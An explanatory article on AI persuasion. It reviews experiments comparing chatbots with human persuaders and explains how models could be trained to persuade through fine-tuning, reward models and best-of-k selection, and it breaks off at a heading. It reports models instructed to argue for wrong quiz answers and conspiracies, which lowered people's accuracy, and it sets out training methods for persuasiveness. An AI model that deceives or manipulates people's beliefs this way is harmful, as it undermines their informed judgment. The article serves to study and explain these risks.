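# Could training AI on persuasive conversations make it highly effective at changing people's minds?

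## What does it mean to change someone's mind, and how is it measured?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to change what people think or do. Today it is mainly done with chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language and can keep arguing for as long as the other person is willing to talk. In a typical experiment, people state an opinion, discuss it with a chatbot and state it again. On average, their opinions move towards the side the chatbot argued. A developer could use records of what the chatbot wrote and how far each person's opinion moved to train a more persuasive chatbot. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, have tried such training with university partners. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the levers study for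 short, presents their results. It reports persuasion in points on an opinion scale, which are easy to misread.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* defines persuasion as the process of altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter. This definition doesn't specify a method, so it covers both a doctor who changes a patient's opinion with real test results and a swindler who does so with forged ones.

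*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sorts influence by how it works. Coercion relies on incentives that nobody could resist, such as a threat of injury, and exploitation takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. Persuasion is influence that a person could resist, at least in theory. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative persuasion exploits mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the quality of the person's decision. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation, but much manipulation involves no falsehood. For example, someone who works on a friend's guilt to get a loan may say only true things.

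In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. He treats manipulation as a separate activity that skips this process by deceiving them. If a chatbot wins someone over with an invented statistic, that is manipulation but not persuasion on Simon's definition, and both on El-Sayed and colleagues'. The broader sense suits the experiments better, because an opinion scale measures a change in opinion regardless of its cause. In that sense, manipulation is the part of persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning.

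Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames the client about his body. A chatbot can similarly combine accurate figures, wrong ones and flattery in a single reply. Even rational persuasion can lead to a bad outcome. For example, good reasons may convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal when nobody present knows about the child's allergy.

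### Attitudes, beliefs, intentions and behaviour

"Changing someone's mind" can mean changing an attitude (how favourably they regard something, such as a policy), a belief (what they take to be true), an intention (what they mean to do) or their behaviour (what they do). One of these can change without the others. A voter may learn that a new railway will cost twice what she thought and still support it. Another may come to support the railway but still vote for a party that would cancel it, and a third may decide to vote for a candidate who backs it but then stay at home on election day.

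Experiments differ in which of these they record. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* measured a belief. Over three rounds of conversation, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and into the consensus view of academic economists. The researchers then scored each person's answer from 0 to 4, where 0 meant the person had adopted the consensus. Researchers can check a belief like this against expert opinion to tell whether the listener ended up better informed, which they can't do with an attitude towards a policy.

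Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, asked people about their attitudes to immigration or school policy before and after a persuasive message or chat. They then asked separately how confident people felt in their views and how likely they would be to vote for a candidate who shared the view in the message. The voting question measures what people say they would do, rather than how they actually vote. Behaviour is harder to observe, but it can be done. Simon points to a recent preprint in which chatbots were better than experienced campaigners at getting people to give money.

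The levers study measured attitudes, so its results show what people said they thought of a policy shortly after a conversation, but not what they did about it.

### What a language model is, and how training changes it

The program behind a modern chatbot is a language model. It takes in text and calculates how likely each word, or fragment of a word, is to come next. To write, it picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation depends on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers inside it. The smallest model in the levers study has half a billion parameters, and the largest whose size is known has 405 billion. The study's supplement gives an estimate of about 1.7 trillion for GPT-4o, whose true size is unknown.

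Pre-training gives the parameters their first useful values. The model predicts the next fragment of text throughout a very large corpus, and after each batch of predictions the training program slightly adjusts the parameters so that the model assigns a higher probability to the text that actually came next. After pre-training, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are also common in the corpus.

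Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. One form is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are example texts for the model to imitate. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method to turn ten pre-trained models into conversational partners, training them on 100,000 ordinary conversations that had no persuasive purpose. A developer could use the same procedure with conversations that had changed people's minds. Other forms of post-training use scores for a model's replies instead of examples to copy.

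Prompting does not change a model's parameters. A prompt is the text a model receives during use, and it often includes instructions the person chatting never sees. In the levers study, the prompt specified which side of an issue to argue and one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, presenting facts and evidence, or simply being as persuasive as possible. The same model can argue for a tax in one conversation and against it in the next without further training, so any measured effect depends on both the model and its prompt.

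### How the levers study measured persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and ran three rounds of experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. Paid volunteers may not respond as other people would. Each participant passed a short writing test, meant to screen out careless answers, and then received an issue at random. There were 707 issues, ten for the first set of conversations and 697 for the rest. One was whether the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more as a result.

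Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they supported the policy, how much they agreed that it was a bad idea, and how much they agreed that it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second rating, so that on every item 100 meant full agreement with the stance and 0 meant full opposition. Participants also explained their view in their own words.

Participants were then randomly assigned to a treatment or control group. People in the treatment group chatted with a language model instructed to persuade them of a fixed stance. They had to complete at least two turns and could continue for up to ten, and the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Most people in the control group also chatted with a model, but about harmless subjects such as dogs, cats, working from home or the merits of the iPhone. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions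 again.

The persuasive effect is the average opinion of people who received the persuasive message minus the average opinion of a control group who did not. The control group is needed because people's answers change even without persuasion. People reconsider while writing out their reasons, or put the slider in a slightly different place the second time. Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, these changes should affect both groups about equally, and the subtraction removes them. Dropouts could bias the comparison if one group lost more people than the other, or a different kind of person. Between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants dropped out after assignment, depending on the round and conversation. The main results held when the researchers used those people's original answers in place of the missing ones.

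Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of people who took part in the study at 42,357, based on Prolific account numbers. Simon writes of more than 42,000. The abstract in *Science* gives 76,977 participants, which University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) rounds to nearly 77,000. This figure is larger because it adds up the participants in the three rounds (29,560, then 27,605, then 19,812), so a person who came back for a second round is counted twice.

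### A worked example

Suppose a town is debating whether to close its high street to cars, and 200 residents join an experiment (the numbers are invented). Researchers randomly assign 100 of them to a chatbot that argues for the closure and 100 to one that talks about pets. In each group, 60 people start out opposed, with an average rating of 25, and 40 start out in favour, with an average of 75.

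| | Before, both groups | After, control | After, treated | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began opposed (60 per group) | 25 | 27 | 41 | 14 |
| Began in favour (40 per group) | 75 | 74.5 | 78.5 | 4 |
| Everyone (100 per group) | 45 | 46 | 56 | 10 |

The treated group rose 11 points, from 45 to 56. The control group rose one point, from 45 to 46, without any persuasion, so the effect is 56 − 46 = 10 points.

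The first row shows why the control group matters most for people who began opposed. Some of them gave a low rating the first time partly by accident, perhaps by clicking hastily, and their second rating tends to be closer to the middle whatever happens in between. Without a control group, we would credit the chatbot with that two-point shift as well.

The effect is larger among opponents, 14 points against 4, largely because they have more room to move. Someone who starts at 25 can rise by 75 points, while someone who starts at 75 can rise by only 25. Supporters have probably also heard much of the case already, so the chatbot has less to add. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same pattern in the levers study, with an average effect of 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 among those who initially disagreed with the stance. Comparing a figure for opponents in one experiment with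 a figure for all participants in another may therefore suggest a difference in persuasiveness that doesn't exist.

### Why ten points does not mean one person in ten

The levers study gives its effects in "percentage points". These are points on the opinion scale, but they could be mistaken for the percentage of participants who changed their minds.

An average shift of 10 points among 100 people can come about in very different ways. All of them might move 10 points towards the stance. Or 50 might move 25 points towards it, 25 might move 10 points away in irritation, and the other 25 might not move. Or ten might move from 0 to 100 while the other ninety don't move at all. Only in this last, far-fetched case has one person in ten completely changed their mind.

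The average shift does not show how many people changed sides. If everyone moves up by exactly 10 points, only those who began within 10 points below the midpoint of 50 cross it, and there might be thirty such people in the group or none. Simon compares the typical shift to someone who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. That is a fair picture of the average, but any particular person may have moved differently. Researchers never observe the same person both with and without the persuasive chat, so they cannot tell exactly how much of one individual's change the chatbot caused.

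Percentages can also mislead when they compare two effects. If one chatbot moves opinion by 8 points on a 100-point scale and another moves it by 10, the second is 25 per cent more persuasive, but the difference is 2 points.

### Seeming persuasive, and trying to persuade

An easier way to study persuasion is to show people a text and ask how convincing they find it. These ratings are informative, but they cannot replace measuring whether opinions changed. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that messages people like are often persuasive too, but that making a message more likable does not necessarily make it more persuasive. In Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their own ideology, and were willing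 to donate more to politicians who used them. However, a conservative may find a conservative message convincing because she already agrees with it, so her high rating does not show that her opinion changed.

In the levers study, participants reported their opinions and also rated whether they had enjoyed the conversation, learned a lot, heard strong arguments and felt understood. If researchers used ratings like these instead of the before-and-after questions, the ratings would be a proxy signal, meaning a stand-in for measured belief change. Proxy signals are tempting as training data because they are easy and cheap to collect.

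Counting how often a model tries to persuade is another, separate measurement. It can show whether a model will argue for a position when asked, or even unasked, but a model can try in every conversation without changing anyone's mind. In two of their three rounds, Hackenburg and colleagues checked for attempts separately by asking participants whether the messages had argued for or against the issue. The smallest model in the study was instructed to persuade, like all the others, but its estimated effect was 1.2 points, with a margin of error that just reached zero.

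## How persuasive are AI models without special training?

In typed conversations, commercial AI models given only a prompt already change people's opinions more than professional persuaders do. Training on persuasive conversations would have to improve on that level of persuasiveness, not on an average person's.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers. Across four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. Preregistration means the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data, so readers can check whether the analysis changed afterwards.

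Hackenburg also led the levers study, and the first three experiments measured the persuasive effect in much the same way, except that the persuader could be a person or an AI. They covered ten British issues, including whether to keep the monarchy, legalise assisted suicide or raise the state pension age. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

### Six commercial models against professionals

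The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI's Grok 4.20. Hackenburg and colleagues describe no persuasion training for any of them. They used prompts, which in the first three experiments told the models to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in the levers study. All six models had already gone through their developers' post-training, so the results show how persuasive finished products can be when prompted, rather than how persuasive a model would be straight after pre-training.

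The 295 human persuaders included experts who had time to prepare and could win money, including bonuses of £1,000. The debaters had competed at world championships, and each held about five practice conversations with real participants before the first experiment. The tournament winners had come through four rounds of an online persuasion contest. The 19 canvassers worked for a British firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance.

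The models beat all of these groups. The canvassers' persuasive effect was 6.9 points, and the models' effect was nearly 13 points. That is a gap of 5.9 points, with a margin of error from 4.3 to 7.5 points. Between 3.5 and 5 per cent of participants, depending on the experiment, left before giving a final answer. In the first two experiments, the human persuaders lost more participants than the models did, which could have skewed the comparison. But the models stayed ahead even under the least favourable assumptions about who had left.

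The contest took place over text chat, which suits the models. Canvassers normally rely on their voice and presence as well as their words, and the researchers accept that people might do better by phone, on video or face to face. They also disabled copying and pasting, to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker who could use prepared answers would be faster.

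### What happened when the AI had to slow down

In the second experiment, the researchers tested whether the debaters had lost because they didn't know what worked in this kind of chat. A coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, look through their own past results and read what the AI would have written at key moments, but they still lost.

The researchers then handicapped the AI by matching its messages to the debaters' average of 51 words and making it wait about 92 seconds before replying. Some models kept writing more than their prompts asked for and others less, so the researchers gave each model a new target length every day. The target was (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*), where *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already completed. A model that had averaged 61 words by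 the halfway point would get a target of 41 for the remainder, to bring its overall average back to 51.

Under these limits, the coached debaters tied with the AI. The AI's fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat and felt understood fell by about half as much, and they found the slower AI more human.

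Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write in a short time. The test can't separate the effects of speed, length and factual content, because the limits changed all three together. The advantage is still real despite the tie, because outside an experiment nobody is likely to make a persuasive chatbot wait a minute and a half before it answers.

### Donations to Save the Children

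The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. For the AI, they used Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, and prompted it to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

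In the paper's first version, people who talked to the AI gave 17.2 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and its donors also gave more on average. The revised version reports that the AI's effect was more than three times the canvassers'.

That ratio is less exact than it sounds because, in the first version, the margin of error on the canvassers' effect runs from zero to 12.8 pence, and dividing by a number that might be close to zero can give almost any answer. The difference between the two effects, 10.8 pence, is more reliable, with a margin of error from 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

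Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound, so the result may be weak evidence about real donations. AppcoUK's record supports the objection. Its donors gave about £36 each on average, many times the whole bonus, and they gave their own money rather than money a researcher had just handed them. The experiment shows that the AI's advantage can extend from stated opinions to a small, real choice, but not that a chatbot could raise more than AppcoUK's staff at their usual work.

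### Why earlier studies found rough parity

Research up to 2025 suggested that language models and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared language models directly with human persuaders or human-written messages. The studies had 17,422 participants and yielded 12 estimates. The average difference (Hedges' g) was 0.02 in favour of the models, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

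Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. Researchers can use it to combine studies that used different scales. If the typical spread of people's opinions is 25 points, a g of 0.02 is a difference of half a point.

The results vary widely around the average. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76 per cent of this variation reflects real differences between the studies and the rest is chance. The studies used different models, formats and measures of persuasion. Five of the 12 estimates come from the older models GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and in all five people read a single message of under 200 words. Others come from live conversations with GPT-4 or with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Two of the 12 use people's ratings of how effective a message seemed, which is a proxy for persuasion,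 while others use quiz answers or changes in attitude.

When the researchers tested the model, the format and the subject separately, none clearly explained the variation. Together, they accounted for about 82 per cent of it, but with only 12 estimates, a calculation with several factors can fit the results well by chance. The factors also overlap. Every GPT-3 estimate comes from a one-off message and every Claude estimate from a conversation, so we can't tell from these studies how much of any difference is due to better models and how much to letting them reply.

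The search for studies ended in May 2025 and covered none of the six models in the expert comparison. The parity result is best read as an average over older systems, many of which could send only one short message.

### Conversation against a single message

In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of format more directly by comparing an AI conversation with a static AI-written message. The conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive in one comparison and 52 per cent more in another. These percentages compare the sizes of the two effects and are not points on the opinion scale.

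The 200-word static message takes about a minute to read and has roughly two-thirds of the effect of the ten-minute conversation, which is 41 or 52 per cent more persuasive. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bulgarian account of a Bloomberg column, seems to understate the message's effect when it describes the message as not especially persuasive and credits the conversation with the real effect. For someone who wants to reach many people briefly, the static message might be the better tool.

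The extra third is not guaranteed. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A model can answer objections and add arguments in a conversation, but it may not do this well. Differences in chat length, issues and models could all contribute to the different results.

### Truth and deception in a paid quiz

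One of the seven studies in the meta-analysis did find a clear lead for AI, and it tested whether the lead held when the AI argued for something false. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, chatted with them about each question. The persuader was randomly instructed to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

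People followed Claude's advice 67.5 per cent of the time and human advice 59.9 per cent of the time. These figures include people who would have chosen the advised answer anyway, so a comparison with 180 people who took the quiz alone is more informative.

| Percentage of answers correct | Alone | With a human persuader | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2 | 78.0 | 82.4 |
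| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2 | 62.4 | 55.1 |

Claude raised people's accuracy on the quiz by 12 points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by 15 when it argued for wrong ones. Both effects were larger than those of the human persuaders. The gap between 12 and 15 may be partly because people got 70 per cent right on their own, which left more room to fall than to rise. Arguing for wrong answers is the kind of manipulation that matters for this subject, and Claude needed only an instruction to do it, not special training.

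The human persuaders here were ordinary participants with a financial incentive, rather than experts. They also wrote much less than Claude, about 14 words per question compared with 70. Slowing down the AI removed this imbalance in the later contest with the debaters.

A second experiment produced a weaker result with a different model. People followed DeepSeek v3, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, 62.6 per cent of the time, against 59.3 per cent for human persuaders on the same types of question, a gap small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek had a clear lead only when arguing for wrong answers. This experiment had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment, and differences between the two groups of quiz takers could have affected the comparison.

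The models' lead also shrank as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each question, leaving it about four ahead by the tenth. Most of the decline came from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. After people had seen through one of these attempts, staying at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer, they followed Claude's later advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6. There was no such drop for human persuaders. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that listeners who meet the same persuader again may learn to discount it after it tries to deceive them, an effect that an experiment with a single conversation would miss.

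### Voters in three countries

People tend to hold on to their choice of candidate more firmly than their quiz answers, particularly near an election. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could shift that choice before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The US experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*.

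Lin and colleagues used prompts to make the American chatbots favor a candidate, so their results are also evidence about models without persuasion training. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) incorrectly describes these chatbots as "trained to favor" a candidate. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely voters for Donald Trump 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres put that at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by a little over two points, according to the website Brewminate, and the shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points. The American shifts may have been smaller because Americans had already heard nearly everything about Trump and Harris.

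Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The table compares people whose chatbot argued for a candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the rival.

| Election | Chatbot supported | Extra percentage who would vote for that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
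| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These numbers show the gap between two groups whose chatbots argued for opposite sides, so they aren't comparable to the persuasive effects in the levers study. If each chatbot moved five voters in a hundred toward its side, the gap would be ten points. The figures are useful for comparing countries, but comparing them with the canvassers' 6.9 points would overstate the chatbots' effect.

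In Canada and Poland, some participants talked to a version of the chatbot instructed to avoid facts and evidence. For Poilievre, this reduced the gap from 9.8 points to about three. For Carney and in Poland, the researchers found no clear difference in voting intentions between the two versions. The evidence that facts help the chatbot change voting intentions therefore comes mainly from the Poilievre result.

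In the United States, supporters who talked to their own candidate's chatbot also rated their likelihood of voting about two points higher than supporters who talked to the rival's. In Canada, Carney supporters who had been less than certain to vote became 5.4 points more likely to after talking to his chatbot, while those who had been 100 per cent certain became slightly less certain, which could largely be the usual drift of extreme answers towards the middle. Overall, Carney supporters who talked to his chatbot showed no clear gain over those who talked to the rival's.

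Participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The warning didn't prevent the effect, although it may have made people argue back harder or listen more closely.

### Conspiracy beliefs

Beliefs in conspiracy theories are reputed to be even harder to change. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 discuss such theories with people who believed them. Linch recounts that belief fell by 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later, a far better result than earlier attempts had achieved. A fall of that size would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The experiment had no human persuaders, so it couldn't show whether a patient and well-informed person would have done as well.

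Later studies found that chatbots can also persuade people of falsehoods. This is less comforting than the earlier result, which many people took as good news because the chatbot was correcting false beliefs. In 2026, Costello and colleagues published a paper on the reverse case, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Liu and colleagues had also included conspiracy theories in their second quiz, alongside questions on finance, trivia and illusions. People who took that quiz alone got 75.3 per cent of the answers right, compared with 83.6 per cent when DeepSeek argued for the right answers and 57.8 per cent when it argued for the wrong ones.

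## How would a model be trained on persuasive conversations?

The models in the previous section needed only a prompt to persuade people. Before researchers tried training models to persuade on a large scale, writers on AI risk argued that such training could make a model more persuasive.

### The early case for training

Training generally makes a model better at whatever the training rewards, if there is a clear measure of success and plenty of examples. Persuasion seems to meet both conditions, because researchers can measure a shift in opinion after a chat of only a few minutes.

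Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, estimated that a developer with $100 million could pay people $20 an hour for five million hours, enough to collect 30 million ten-minute chats as examples. That is over 500 times the 56,283 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues later used to train their reward model, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The estimate covers only wages, and some of the money would have to pay for a control group.

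Barnes also thought that short conversations suit the way models learn. A model could start by imitating skilled human persuaders. She expected training on conversations to be much easier than training a model to act in the world over long periods, even if researchers waited several days before asking for people's opinions.

She had doubts about the measurements, though. An answer given straight after a chat shows only a short-term change, and people don't always report their beliefs accurately. Follow-up surveys would help, but large amounts of data on lasting changes in belief and behaviour are harder to collect. She also suspected that people are hard to manipulate, because evolution would have favoured those who could resist it. Canvassing and other brief political contacts, she noted, seemed to have small effects. The experiments in the previous section have weakened that last doubt,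 at least for opinions measured right after a conversation.

Barnes estimated a 15 per cent chance that about $100 million of extra effort could produce an AI capable of "highly competent persuasion" at least a year before AI became capable of long-term strategic planning. About half of people would come to trust such an AI more than any other source of information, at least for a few days, even after being warned that it might lie to them. She gave a 30 per cent chance to a companion chatbot that could influence its users' opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. She called these numbers "very made-up". Both outcomes are far more extreme than a ten-point shift on an opinion scale, so someone could accept her low odds and still expect training to make a chatbot noticeably more persuasive.

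Another advantage, according to *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), is that a model can write many candidate replies and send the most persuasive one, much as a politician could choose the best speech from a team of speechwriters. It can also draw on its conversations with everyone else, so a health chatbot, for example, could learn from more patients than the most experienced doctor ever meets. But Burtell and Woodside noted that a chatbot has no body language or first-hand experience, and that people may distrust it because it is new or because they distrust the company that runs it.

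None of these writers tested the training. Whether it works depends largely on how much we can learn from one conversation's outcome about what the persuader did well, and the available methods use that outcome in different ways.

### The data and the methods

A useful training record contains the prompt, the full conversation and the listener's ratings before and after it. Hackenburg and colleagues collected these records in the first round of the levers study, before they had trained any of their models to persuade.

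Online debates are another possible source of training data. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikani and Sicilia, 2026) analysed debates on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people publicly acknowledge that someone has changed their view. These acknowledgements are ready-made labels, but they come from people who chose to join a debate forum, and they don't show how far an opinion moved.

| Method | What it learns from | What it changes |
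|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Conversations that went well | The persuading model |
| Reward model with best-of-k selection | Good and bad conversations, with their outcomes | Which reply the listener receives |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of texts, one of which did better | The persuading model |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own new replies, each with a reward | The persuading model |

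### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer picks out conversations that moved people a long way and trains the model to imitate the persuader's side of them. Hackenburg and colleagues used 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used the same method on single messages, and their paper gives the standard formula. In slightly simpler notation, it is

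loss = − average of Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce. Here *x* is everything the model responds to, including the prompt and the conversation so far, *y* is the reply to imitate, and *y*ₜ is the *t*-th fragment of that reply. The model gives that fragment the probability *p*, based on *x* and the earlier fragments. The sum (Σ) covers all the fragments in a reply, and the average covers all the replies in the training set. A correct next fragment adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the model gave it only 0.05. Training therefore makes the example replies more probable, just as pre-training does with ordinary text.

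The formula doesn't measure persuasion. The developer uses listeners' ratings only to choose which conversations to include. After that, every fragment of a reply counts equally, whether it belongs to the argument that persuaded the listener or to a clumsy remark that almost put her off.

Dalmiere and colleagues trained their model on pairs of claims and arguments from a dataset that Anthropic had published. They don't mention filtering the arguments at this stage by how much each had changed readers' minds, so the model could learn from this stage what persuasive writing generally looks like, but not which arguments had worked best.

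Opponents of a position tend to change their opinions more than supporters do, so a developer who selected the conversations with the largest changes would collect mostly conversations with opponents. Comparing each conversation with others whose listeners started from a similar opinion would be fairer.

### Why imitation copies mostly luck

Even after that correction, a conversation may succeed for reasons that have little to do with the persuader. One listener may have been about to change her mind anyway, while another is tired and moves the slider carelessly. Define a conversation's quality as how far the persuader's messages would move an average listener, and suppose, for illustration, that quality has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 3 points. Suppose also that differences between listeners add variation with a standard deviation of 15 points.

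If quality and luck are independent, their variances add, so the measured changes have a standard deviation of √(3² + 15²), or about 15.3 points. In a normal distribution, the top tenth averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the most successful tenth of conversations will look 1.755 × 15.3 ≈ 27 points better than average.

Quality accounts for only 3² / (3² + 15²) of the variation, or about 4 per cent, so on average it accounts for about 1 of those 27 points. The other 26 come from luck with the listener. A model that learned to imitate these conversations perfectly would be only about 1 point more persuasive than before.

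Selecting conversations more strictly helps a little. The top 1% would appear about 41 points better than average, and their actual quality would be about 1.6 points better. But the developer would need ten times as many conversations to choose from to fill a training set of the same size.

Averaging over more listeners would help much more. If 25 people could have the same conversation, the variation from luck in their average result would fall from 15 points to 3, and the top tenth would be about 3.7 points better in quality. Any number of people can read the same fixed message, but a live conversation is harder to repeat because each listener says something different.

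### Reward models and best-of-k selection

A reward model can learn from unsuccessful conversations too. Hackenburg and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o to predict how persuasive a conversation would turn out to be, given only the part up to a certain point. A simple way to train such a predictor is to reduce its squared error:

loss = average of (*r*(*x*, *y*) − *d*)²

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the opinion change the reward model predicts if reply *y* follows conversation *x*, and *d* is the change the researchers measured. Squared error is smallest when the model predicts the average outcome of similar conversations. With enough examples, the effects of listeners who happened to be easy or hard to persuade largely cancel out in that average, whereas a training set of only successes contains mostly listeners who were easy to persuade.

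In similar forecasting work, Freeborn and colleagues gave language models the first half of a forum debate and asked how likely someone was to acknowledge a change of view. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied how to predict changes in people's beliefs during conversations with manipulative models.

At each turn, the persuading model writes several candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the listener receives only the one with the highest score. Hackenburg and colleagues used at least 12 candidates per turn in their second round of experiments and 20 in the third. In a seven-turn conversation, the persuading model would write at least 84 candidates in the second round and 140 in the third, and the listener would see seven.

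Best-of-k selection does not change the persuading model's parameters (its weights), so without the reward model it would write as it did before. The researchers could therefore use this method on GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which they could not fine-tune. They also combined the two methods, with a supervised fine-tuned model writing the candidates and the reward model choosing among them.

Descriptions of the study sometimes conflate these methods. In the University of Oxford's announcement, Hackenburg says that very small models "can be fine-tuned" to be as persuasive as massive commercial ones. But the small model that matched one version of GPT-4o did so with best-of-k selection, and had itself been fine-tuned only for ordinary conversation. To make it more persuasive, the researchers fine-tuned the reward model, which was a version of GPT-4o. Running the small model in the same way would therefore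 require the larger model too.

### What choosing the best reply can gain

How much selection helps depends on how different the candidates are and how well the reward model can rank them. Suppose the possible replies to a message vary in their true effect with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with those true effects. (These numbers are illustrative too.) A correlation of 0 would mean the scores were useless for ranking the replies, and a correlation of 1 would mean they ranked them perfectly. If both follow a bell-shaped distribution, the average gain is

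gain = correlation × standard deviation × *m*

where *m* is how many standard deviations the best of *k* random draws is above the mean, on average. For 12 draws, *m* is about 1.63, so the gain is 0.4 × 1 × 1.63 ≈ 0.65 points. For 20 draws, *m* is about 1.87 and the gain is about 0.75 points.

Eight extra candidate replies add only a tenth of a point, and even 100 candidates would bring the gain to only 1 point. With a reward model whose correlation is 0.8, the original 12 candidates would give a gain of 1.3 points, so a developer would do better to improve the reward model than to generate more replies.

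These gains are for a single reply. If they added up fully over seven turns, choosing among 12 candidate replies each time would gain about 4.6 points. But the gains may well overlap, because a good argument in the second message can reduce how much the fifth adds.

The reward model's predictions have to correlate with outcomes among replies to the same person at the same moment. A reward model could predict outcomes well overall just by recognising which listeners are easy to persuade, but that wouldn't help it choose among the 12 candidate replies, which are all for the same listener.

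Selection also helps little if all the candidates make the same argument in slightly different words. In the levers study, all the candidates for a given turn came from the same prompt, so if the prompt asked for stories, the reward model could only choose among replies written to tell stories. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing among replies from different prompts would work better. They also suggest that commercial models may gain less from selection because their replies are more alike.

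### Preference optimisation

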